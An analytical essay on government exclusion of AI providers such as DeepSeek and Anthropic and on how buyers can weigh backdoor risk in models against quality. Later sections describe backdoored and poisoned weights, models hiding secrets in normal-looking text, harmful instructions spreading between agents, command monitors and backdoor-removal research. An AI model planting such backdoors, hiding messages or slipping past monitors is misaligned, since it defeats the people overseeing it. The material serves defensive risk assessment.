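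Companies can reduce the cost of replacing a model by keeping their training data and tests in a form that works with any model. Airbnb, for example, could then fine-tune a permitted model on the same support cases to measure how much worse its summaries would be under an allowlist and estimate the cost of the replacement.

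## When governments decide which providers are trusted

Sometimes a government decides which providers its agencies and suppliers may use. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying or using DeepSeek's products. Private businesses may still use them, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports. The order is weak evidence that DeepSeek's weights are dangerous, because DHS's reasons mostly concern the data that DeepSeek collects.

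### How the DeepSeek order works

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the law to 2017, when DHS told agencies to stop using software from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Under the Act, an interagency council investigates a supplier and makes a recommendation. The Director of National Intelligence can then issue an order for intelligence systems, the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, and the Secretary of Defense for military systems. The supplier has 30 days to object to the recommendation and can challenge an order in a federal appeals court.

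Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes DHS's DeepSeek order (2026-01, dated 24 July). Civilian agencies must drop DeepSeek and its affiliates from their purchasing, including approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove existing products immediately or ask for an exception. The order doesn't cover national security systems or those that hold the most sensitive intelligence, which other officials are responsible for.

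An agency that wants an exception has to apply in writing within 60 days of the order being issued. The application has to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical part of the agency's work, and describe any other safeguards the agency could use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant the exception. Until the products are removed, DHS encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic and log attempts to move data out.

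DHS published the order, dated 24 July, 88 days later. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. Agencies presumably received it directly, but a company that sold an agency a product built on DeepSeek may not have known that the agency needed to apply for an exception.

According to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a standard clause in federal contracts bars contractors from supplying a banned product to the government or using one in carrying out the contract. The clause also requires them to check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least once every three months.

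After the first order under the Act, the National Law Review complained that contractors could only guess what counted as prohibited use. For example, a contractor's programmer might ask an assistant built on DeepSeek to write one function of a tax agency's software. The finished software would contain none of DeepSeek's weights, but the contractor would arguably have used DeepSeek to perform the contract.

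When it bids, a contractor must also declare that it has made a "reasonable inquiry", which means checking the information it already holds and does not require an audit. If a supplier has hidden its base model, the contractor can honestly make this declaration while running DeepSeek's weights.

That first order, in 2025, excluded the Swiss security company Acronis from intelligence contracts. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) describes the order as indefinite and covering every Acronis product. The public entry gave no reasons. Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* shows that it referred readers to a notice sent to Acronis and to a dashboard on a classified network. Outside buyers therefore learned that American intelligence distrusted Acronis, but could not judge whether the reason applied to their own use. DHS at least published a summary of its case against DeepSeek.

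### What counts as a DeepSeek product

Agencies have to remove DeepSeek's own products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". In ordinary technical usage, an implementation is a working installation, but it is still unclear how much of DeepSeek a product has to contain before the order applies to it.

| Arrangement | Sends data to DeepSeek | Contains DeepSeek's weights | Covered by the order |
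|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or hosted service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek's weights hosted by an American company | No | Yes | Almost certainly |
| An American company's fine-tune, run on the agency's own machines | No | Yes, altered | Very probably |
| A model with another base, trained on DeepSeek's answers | No | No | Unclear |

The hosted cases are fairly easy to decide. An American host gives the agency access to a DeepSeek model, so the agency probably could not keep the service without an exception, even if no prompt leaves the United States.

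An agency could run R1 1776, a fine-tune of DeepSeek-R1, on its own machine with no internet connection. The American company Perplexity released the model in 2025, after training DeepSeek-R1 further to answer questions that the original censored. R1 1776 still fits the order's wording because Perplexity developed it from DeepSeek's weights, and nothing suggests that training on political questions would have removed an unrelated backdoor.

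A model trained on DeepSeek's answers but not built from its weights is harder to classify. NVIDIA trained its Llama Nemotron reasoning models, which start from Meta's Llama, partly on answers written by DeepSeek-R1. DHS probably meant to cover only products that contain a DeepSeek model, although a cautious contractor would ask. That reading is easier to apply and fits DHS's reasons better. A literal reading would cover Nemotron too, because NVIDIA "used" a running copy of DeepSeek to develop it, but it would also cover any program that a developer wrote with DeepSeek's help and would oblige agencies to investigate how every supplier produced its training data.

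Even the narrow reading is difficult to enforce. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls tracking third-party implementations a major challenge. An agency can find DeepSeek's app by looking for connections to DeepSeek's servers, but a renamed DeepSeek model running on an American server doesn't connect to them.

### Data leakage, foreign control or poisoned weights

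DHS gives several reasons for the order. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government wide access to companies' systems. Its hosted service collects personal information and may track users, so prompts from federal employees could reveal useful intelligence. Researchers also found serious vulnerabilities in its iPhone app. Bot Mutiny lists only one reason that is about the weights: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities."

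Because it uses the word "may", that sentence is true of any model from any provider. DHS does not report finding a backdoor. It refers to the council's recommendation and to "affiliated evidence". That evidence could include something more specific, but a private buyer can't base a decision on what it hasn't seen.

An organisation can use DeepSeek's models without sending prompts to China by running the weights itself and blocking outside connections. The order forbids this as well as the use of DeepSeek's own hosting. A narrower ban on DeepSeek's app and servers would have dealt with most of DHS's stated concerns while restricting the choice of models less.

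Running the model domestically does not remove a backdoor that makes it write insecure code, because the backdoor is in the weights. An agency worried about this has to exclude the weights or limit what the model can affect. Senator Tom Cotton made this argument in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, quoted in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He warned of backdoors in Chinese open-weight models and wrote that "auditing produces limited assurances". He is right about auditing, but scanners are just as limited on American models, so his case depends on Chinese providers being more likely to plant a backdoor.

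In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) stresses that Chinese providers remain subject to the National Intelligence Law even when they give their models away. The Chinese government could order a provider to poison its next release or hand over its users' prompts, but it can't change a copy that an American agency has already downloaded. An agency could therefore reduce this risk by keeping a version it has tested and refusing updates, although it would still be exposed to anything planted before the download.

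The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese models also warn that criminals will use them. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. The attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Excluding DeepSeek from their own systems would not have made the banks safer, because the attacker supplied the model. The warning is relevant to whether such models should be public at all, but has little to do with which base model a bank should choose.

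### Four other ways to write the rule

The contract clause from GSA, the government's purchasing agency, took effect the day before DHS published its order. It is milder than the order because contractors must favour American models but may still use a Chinese one. The two rules overlap for contractors serving civilian agencies. Such a contractor might be able to justify using Alibaba's Qwen under GSA's clause, but DHS's order rules out DeepSeek, whatever the justification, unless CISA has approved an exception. Neither document gives a reason for treating Alibaba's weights as safer than DeepSeek's.

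The House committees would remove that difference. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees' 12 recommendations include banning every Chinese model from federal systems and government contracts, with waivers in limited cases. The ban would also cover the riskiest uses in critical infrastructure. Smalley lists other recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, an American open-weight programme and systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

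If Congress banned Chinese models before requiring records of lineage, agencies would remove those whose suppliers had disclosed their origin and keep those whose suppliers had not, which would punish disclosure. The waiver process would also need to cover testing, since evaluating a model requires running it. An earlier bill, which SecurityWeek reported in 2025, would have had the same federal council identify AI systems controlled by foreign adversaries, and it exempted research and counterterrorism.

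The Trump administration has also considered requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models without banning it. In November 2026 the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb do this on their websites, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear how much support the idea had.

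Such a rule would help buyers apply their own allowlists. It would work better if every company had to name its base model, wherever the model came from. A notice that reveals only Chinese models doesn't help a Canadian hospital that wants to avoid depending on American ones, and it gives suppliers a reason to argue about whether a heavily altered model is still Chinese.

China reviews individual models instead of naming companies to avoid. Since August 2023, providers of public chatbots and similar services in mainland China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under technical guidance from February 2024, companies that built on someone else's base model were supposed to choose one already registered, which turned the register into an allowlist. In 2025 Alibaba's chairman said that Apple had chosen his company's AI for iPhones sold in China.

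The Chinese assessment is mostly about content. Under the 2024 guidance, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it was supposed to refuse. This kind of test can catch a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party when asked about it directly, but it would almost certainly miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger, for the same reasons an ordinary benchmark would. Reviewing each model does have one advantage over DHS's approach, which is that a provider can get a better model approved. Changes to DeepSeek's next release would not by themselves lift an order against the whole company.

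### The designation of Anthropic

In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic, an American provider, a "supply-chain risk to national security", one of the US government's strongest security labels. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. This followed months of argument over military use of Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

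GigaLaw's *Trump Orders U.S. Agencies to Stop Using Anthropic's Products* reports that the label barred companies working with the military from doing business with Anthropic, and that the government had previously used the process only against foreign companies. Anthropic argued that the law covered only the use of Claude in military contracts. Under that reading, a military contractor could still use Claude for its civilian customers.

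One of the laws behind the designation defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. This definition clearly covers a planted backdoor, but it fits a supplier that openly refuses two uses of its product much less well, because the customer knows about the refusal and can buy from someone else.

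The government's lawyers also made a more technical argument, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation the company objected to. That is a reasonable worry about any model whose provider controls the updates, but it is not evidence that anyone had tampered with Claude. The Pentagon could have addressed the worry by insisting on a fixed version that only the military could change.

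The government's conduct also makes a hidden technical danger look unlikely. Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* describes a six-month phase-out, which suggests officials saw no urgent danger, although an agency might accept some risk while it replaces a model that staff rely on. In a statement supporting the president, GSA said it rejected "attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security", which is a complaint about the company's attitude rather than its model.

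Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, one of them a separate power in the 2018 Act that DHS later used against DeepSeek. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures because she found they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. Neither of these early rulings was based on a fault in Claude's weights.

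A private company that blocked the provider because of the designation would have lost access to some of the strongest hosted models without reducing its risk of a backdoor. A military contractor still had to take the designation seriously for legal reasons.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a government may leave a company off a list for diplomatic reasons. The Entity List restricts what American technology a foreign company can buy. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, was already on the list. In June 2026, a buyer who used the list as a guide to unsafe models would therefore have rejected GLM and accepted DeepSeek. DHS signed its order against DeepSeek the following month.

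### Huawei, ZTE and the case for blanket exclusion

The best argument for excluding a whole country's models early is that removing them later could cost far more. The House chairmen cite the example of the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that their equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually provided $1.9 billion to "rip and replace" it, then added $3.1 billion four years later because the first sum was too small.

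Models are easier to replace than radio equipment because the work doesn't involve climbing towers. Even DoorDash's hardest replacements would take months, not years. Finding the models is harder than replacing them. A carrier knows which masts it owns, but a company can be running a model that reached it through several suppliers under a different name. Each new product built on that model adds another system that someone would later have to find.

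Chinese models are also spreading faster than Huawei's equipment did. Fedasiuk writes that their share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. This probably overstates the change, because the figures closely match the lowest and highest weekly shares on OpenRouter, whose customers are not typical. Even a much smaller rise would give a government less time to act than it had with Huawei.

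A blanket rule is also simple to apply. An agency with two security specialists can check a supplier's declaration that its product contains no Chinese model, but it cannot judge how honest each Chinese laboratory is. If Chinese intelligence ever had a popular model poisoned, federal agencies would be likelier targets than most businesses.

The Huawei comparison shows that delay is expensive once a government has decided to remove something. It is weaker evidence of danger, and whether removal is justified depends on the risk. A ban could also be hard to enforce outside government. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that an outright ban might be nearly impossible, because the weights are already available to download.

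Businesses have to plan for the possibility that the government will force them to replace a model, even if they are sure its weights are clean. Suppose a company puts the chance of this at 30% and the cost of replacement at $2 million. It should count an expected cost of $600,000 when it compares the model with an American one.

### Security standards for every provider

Governments could instead set security requirements that every model must meet, whoever made it. They could require signed weights, a full record of the base models and training data, two-person approval for changes to the training system, and quick reporting of security failures. They would then allow or exclude American and Chinese providers alike based on whether they complied.

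Such standards address risks that a ban on one country's models does not, such as a rogue employee in California or a poisoned web page that every laboratory has collected. They are weak against dishonest providers, because a provider that had planted a backdoor on purpose would sign the poisoned weights and submit paperwork that looked in order. Inspectors might detect the deception if they could question staff and examine the training systems, but American inspectors are unlikely to get that access in Beijing or Hangzhou.

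The earlier estimate of the chance that a model is poisoned, *P* ≈ *h* + *i* + *b* + *w*, helps to compare the two policies. Exclusion lowers *h*, the chance of deliberate poisoning by the provider. Standards mainly lower the other three, which cover insiders, intruders and public data. Take the same invented figures, in which those three add up to 20 in 100,000 for every provider and *h* is 1 for a trusted one, and suppose that good standards would halve the 20:

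| Chance of deliberate poisoning by the distrusted provider | No rule | Exclusion only | Standards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100,000 | 70 | 21 | 60 | 11 |
| 5 in 100,000 | 25 | 21 | 15 | 11 |

Exclusion does far more than standards if the distrusted provider is quite likely to plant a backdoor. If the provider is only slightly less honest than its rivals, standards do more, and the buyer keeps the better model. Intelligence agencies may have evidence about *h* that no business can get, which is a reason to give weight to a government's exclusion when its stated ground is deliberate tampering. In DeepSeek's case, DHS cited only the possibility of tampering.

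Standards also have to apply to the company that puts a model into a product, because the model's developer may have no reason to comply. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one, and Moonshot and Alibaba have little reason to fill in American forms for people who download their models for free. If Cursor had been required to document the origin of Composer 2 before selling it to the government, it would have had to name Kimi or break the law. It could not have documented how Moonshot trained Kimi without Moonshot's help, and an agency could reasonably have rejected the product for that reason alone.

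## Weighing the risk against the quality for a given use

A company that is legally free to use an excluded model can compare the model's yearly benefit with the extra harm it should expect. The model is worth using only if

*B* > (*p*ᵤ − *p*ₜ)(1 − *m*)*L*.

*B* is the yearly gain in quality and price, in money. *p*ᵤ is the chance that the excluded model causes serious harm within a year, and *p*ₜ is the same chance for the best trusted model. *L* is the loss if nothing limits the harm, and *m* is the share of that loss that safeguards prevent.

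Only the difference between the two probabilities counts, because a trusted model can be poisoned too. Each is the probability of harm to this particular company, which may be much lower than the probability that the model is poisoned, since a backdoor aimed at one bank may never affect a bakery. The rule also assumes that the company would use the same safeguards with either model. If only the excluded model would need an extra safeguard, the company should subtract the cost of that safeguard from *B*.

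### Two examples with invented numbers

Suppose a better coding assistant would save each of 200 programmers two hours a month. At $80 an hour that is worth $384,000 a year, and if the model also costs $16,000 less to run, *B* is $400,000. Suppose too that a break-in through code the assistant wrote would cost $50 million. The added risk at which the company would break even is

*B* / ((1 − *m*)*L*).

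With no safeguards, this is 0.8 percentage points a year. If safeguards stop 80% of the harm, it rises to 4 points.

Now suppose the company wants a model to sort documents on a computer with no network connection. The gain is again $400,000, but the worst outcome is misfiled documents that would cost $500,000 to fix. The break-even point is 80 percentage points of added risk. Hardly anyone would estimate the added risk to be that high, so the company can accept the model without deciding how honest its provider is.

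Booz Allen sees a gap at the low-priced end of the market for models that are both accurate and competitive on price. If that is right, excluded models save the most money on simple, high-volume jobs, and mistakes in many of those jobs do little harm.

### How little anyone knows about the risk

Nobody has a good estimate of *p*ᵤ, and the lack of confirmed incidents limits it only loosely. If each model had a chance *p* of causing serious harm in a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* model-years would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten harmless model-years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a *p* as high as 26%. Getting that limit below 0.8% would take about 373 harmless model-years. A popular model's thousands of users add little to the count. If a backdoor would hit all of them, they amount to roughly one observation, and if it has a single target, the other users' experience is little evidence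 of the risk to that target. This reasoning assumes that victims notice the harm.

It is therefore more useful to work out the break-even point first, then ask whether any reasonable estimate exceeds it. The invented figures used earlier to compare exclusion with security standards gave a 70 in 100,000 chance that a distrusted provider's model is poisoned, against 21 for a trusted one. Even if every poisoned model caused the full $50 million loss within the year, the difference would cost the company an expected $24,500, far less than the $400,000 it gains. But if the chance of deliberate poisoning were above about 1 in 125, the coding assistant would no longer be worth using without safeguards. No public evidence rules out either figure, although the higher one seems unlikely given how few suspicious cases have been made public.

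### When one backdoor harms many users

Expected losses are a poor guide when the harm would hit many users at once. Suppose a software supplier has 1,000 customers, each of whom could lose $1 million. If each customer has a separate 0.1% chance of that loss each year, the supplier can expect about one loss a year and budget for it. If they all depend on one model with a 0.1% annual chance of harming everyone, the expected loss is still $1 million a year, but it comes from a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion. Few suppliers would survive that, and an insurer covering many suppliers that use the same model would face all their claims at once.

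Each loss might also be larger. Matsuoka points out that agents with the same dormant rule could damage the backups as well as the original data, or reinfect systems staff had just rebuilt. Outside specialists would be busy with other victims. A company should include these effects and its customers' losses in *L*, and should refuse any bet that could bankrupt it, even if the average outcome is favourable.

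Harm can also multiply within one organisation if its agents exchange messages or share a memory. Matsuoka gives an example, with invented numbers, of two types of agent, one well connected and one more isolated. A compromised agent of the connected type passes a harmful instruction to an average of 0.75 agents of its own type and 0.40 of the isolated type. A compromised agent of the isolated type passes it to 0.45 of its own type and 0.55 of the connected type. The spread would die out within either type alone, but together the two types keep reinfecting each other, and the number of new infections grows by about 9% each round. Isolating messages and removing compromised agents faster can make that number shrink instead.

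### What safeguards do about poisoned weights

Self-hosting protects a company's prompts but doesn't change how the model behaves, so an agent that can read secrets and use the internet can still leak them. Cutting network access stops such uploads, but the block must also cover less obvious routes, such as an image address in the model's answer that a chat window loads automatically. Text that employees send out themselves is harder to control. Matsuoka describes an experiment in which models hid 32-bit secrets in normal-looking text and a receiver recovered them with 87% accuracy. A 256-bit encryption key would take at least eight such texts, which is slow but could be enough for an attacker willing to wait.

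Limits on permissions protect against triggers that nobody has thought of. If an agent lacks permission to delete backups, no trigger can make it delete them. But software outside the model has to enforce the limit. Matsuoka cites tests of an attack that spread between agents through malicious messages. The most specific written warning to the agents reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%, and a poisoned model is probably even less likely to follow such a warning. Running the agents in disposable sandboxes, which kept them from changing the host machine, stopped the full chain of infection. None of the 82 public configurations in the same research had the sandbox switched on.

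Companies can also check each command before it runs. In the monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues built, a small program scores each command in about four milliseconds. It sends the most suspicious ones to a larger model, which checks whether the user's request in the conversation justifies the command. The average delay was about half a second. At the monitor's false-alarm rate of 1.73%, a company whose agents issue 10,000 legitimate commands a day would get 173 false alarms. The people reviewing those alarms may soon start approving everything, as Pallakonda and colleagues expect of users who review commands by hand.

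None of this fixes insecure code that programmers deploy themselves, and reading the code is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) describes a survey of 238 programmers and students and a laboratory study of 30 professionals. Participants using code-generation tools that offered poisoned suggestions produced vulnerable code in 70% to 100% of tasks. Overconfidence is part of the problem. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

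Attacking the finished program is a better check because it doesn't depend on someone spotting a missing line. A tester can create two accounts and see whether one can read the other's data. That would have caught the leak in many of Hirundo's apps, where a standard code scanner found almost nothing. Companies need such tests whichever model they choose, so the cost of ordinary security testing shouldn't count against an excluded model. An early study by Pearce and colleagues, cited in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, found that about 40% of programs from GitHub Copilot were vulnerable, even though nobody suspected a backdoor.

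Since each safeguard works against some harms only, a company has to estimate *m* from the harms it fears. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of the coding assistant's expected loss comes from stolen passwords and 60% from insecure code. If network and permission limits stop 95% of the first and security tests stop half of the second, then

*m* = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68,

and the break-even point is 2.5 percentage points. Without the security tests it would be only 1.3, however well the company had isolated the model.

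### Models that someone has cleaned

Some companies retrain a distrusted model and offer the result as a safer version, as Perplexity did when it turned DeepSeek-R1 into R1 1776. According to eWeek, experts identified about 300 sensitive topics, and Perplexity then trained the model on prompts designed to provoke censored answers. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes tests on more than 1,000 sensitive prompts in several languages and reports maths and reasoning scores similar to the original's. It reports no test for insecure code or hidden triggers.

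Even the censorship that Perplexity had specifically tried to remove came back in one version of R1 1776. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller, 70-billion-parameter R1 1776. They wrote the first words of the model's reasoning so that it went on to list forbidden topics, then asked about each topic and used the ones it refused to discuss as starting points for new lists. A copy compressed to 8 bits refused ten groups of topics that the 16-bit version answered. Perplexity had missed this because it evaluated the 16-bit version but served the 8-bit one to customers. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

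Luria reports that Hirundo's altered Qwen3-Coder no longer showed any of the three security gaps the company had highlighted, and that it built working apps as often as the original on ten other tasks. But the security comparison covered only one kind of app, so a backdoor with a different trigger could have survived. Because Hirundo changed the weights, a buyer also has to trust Hirundo as well as Alibaba.

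Latent adversarial training aims at backdoors whose trigger the defender doesn't know. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's internal state after it reads a prompt *x*, and let *g* be the remaining computation that turns this state into an answer. The training program finds a small change δ to the state that makes a harmful answer more likely, then adjusts the weights so that

*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ)

is a harmless answer. It never has to find the words of the trigger, because it changes the internal state directly.

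In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the backdoors from five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmful requests when a secret phrase appeared. A separate model scored how harmless the answers were. With one trigger present, the score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and to 2.7 when latent adversarial training was added. The five poisoned models had scored between 1.3 and 3.4 with no trigger, so the backdoor had more or less stopped working. The training barely reduced the models' general knowledge.

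The defender had to know roughly what the hidden behaviour was, so Sheshadri and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the method solves the problem raised in *Sleeper Agents*. Training on harmful requests gives no obvious protection against a model that leaves out a login check. All the models tested also had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Planting a known backdoor to displace an unknown one, as Huang and colleagues did, works much better if the defender then removes the planted one. In one version of this removal step, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results with eight kinds of backdoor in six models. Removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such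 as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which concerns the search component of an AI system, the defender's own backdoor disappeared and the attacker's remained.

Disabling a trigger may also leave the rest of the backdoor intact. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied defences that made the original trigger useless in image classifiers. Other patterns, found computationally, still produced the attacker's result more than 90% of the time. Language models may differ, but testing these classifiers with only the original trigger would have wrongly suggested that they were clean.

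The researchers could measure these results because they knew the triggers. Someone who cleans a downloaded model can confirm only that the known bad behaviour has gone. Cleaning may justify a somewhat lower estimate of *p*ᵤ, but not adding the model to the allowlist as if a trusted provider had made it.

### A policy graded by use

An organisation can turn the rule into a policy by setting a ceiling, the largest yearly risk it thinks a distrusted provider's model could plausibly add. It then allows such a model only for uses where the break-even point is above the ceiling.

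| Use | Excluded model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting or summarising offline, where errors are cheap to correct | Allowed | Recorded hash, safe file format, no tools or network |
| Writing ordinary business software | Allowed if the break-even point is above the ceiling | Enforced permission limits, attack tests on finished programs |
| Login and payment code, agents with passwords to live systems, safety-critical equipment | Not allowed | The same safeguards around the trusted model |

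With a ceiling of 2 percentage points, the company in the example would reject the coding assistant without safeguards (0.8 points) and accept it with the mixed safeguards (2.5 points). It would accept the document sorter in either case. Legal bans still apply, so a supplier to a federal agency could not use this table to justify using DeepSeek.

The ceiling is a guess, and a team that wants a particular model can raise its estimates of *B* and *m* until the model passes. Someone outside the team should therefore set the ceiling and estimate *L* before the team compares models. This doesn't remove the guesswork, but a blanket allowlist involves the same guess less visibly, since using one means treating the added risk as too high for every use, including the document sorter.

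The way a company uses a model can also change. Staff may connect last year's offline document sorter to the company's email because it works well, without anyone reconsidering the model. Approval should therefore cover a model together with its permissions, and the system should block new permissions until someone has reviewed them. A company that can't enforce this is probably better off with a blanket rule. The same is probably true of a small company if reviewing each use would cost $100,000 a year and better models would bring in only $40,000.

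Matsuoka's approach implies a more basic objection, that the organisation behind a model and the country it comes from are not evidence of a backdoor, so buyers should assess the exact file and its lineage. Taken literally, this makes *p*ᵤ equal to *p*ₜ for two models with equally well-documented files, and any gain in quality would justify using the excluded one. This is fair criticism of rules based on nationality alone. But examining the file can't rule out a backdoor that its developer planted, so evidence about a particular developer's honesty should affect the estimate, even if the developer's country should count for much less.
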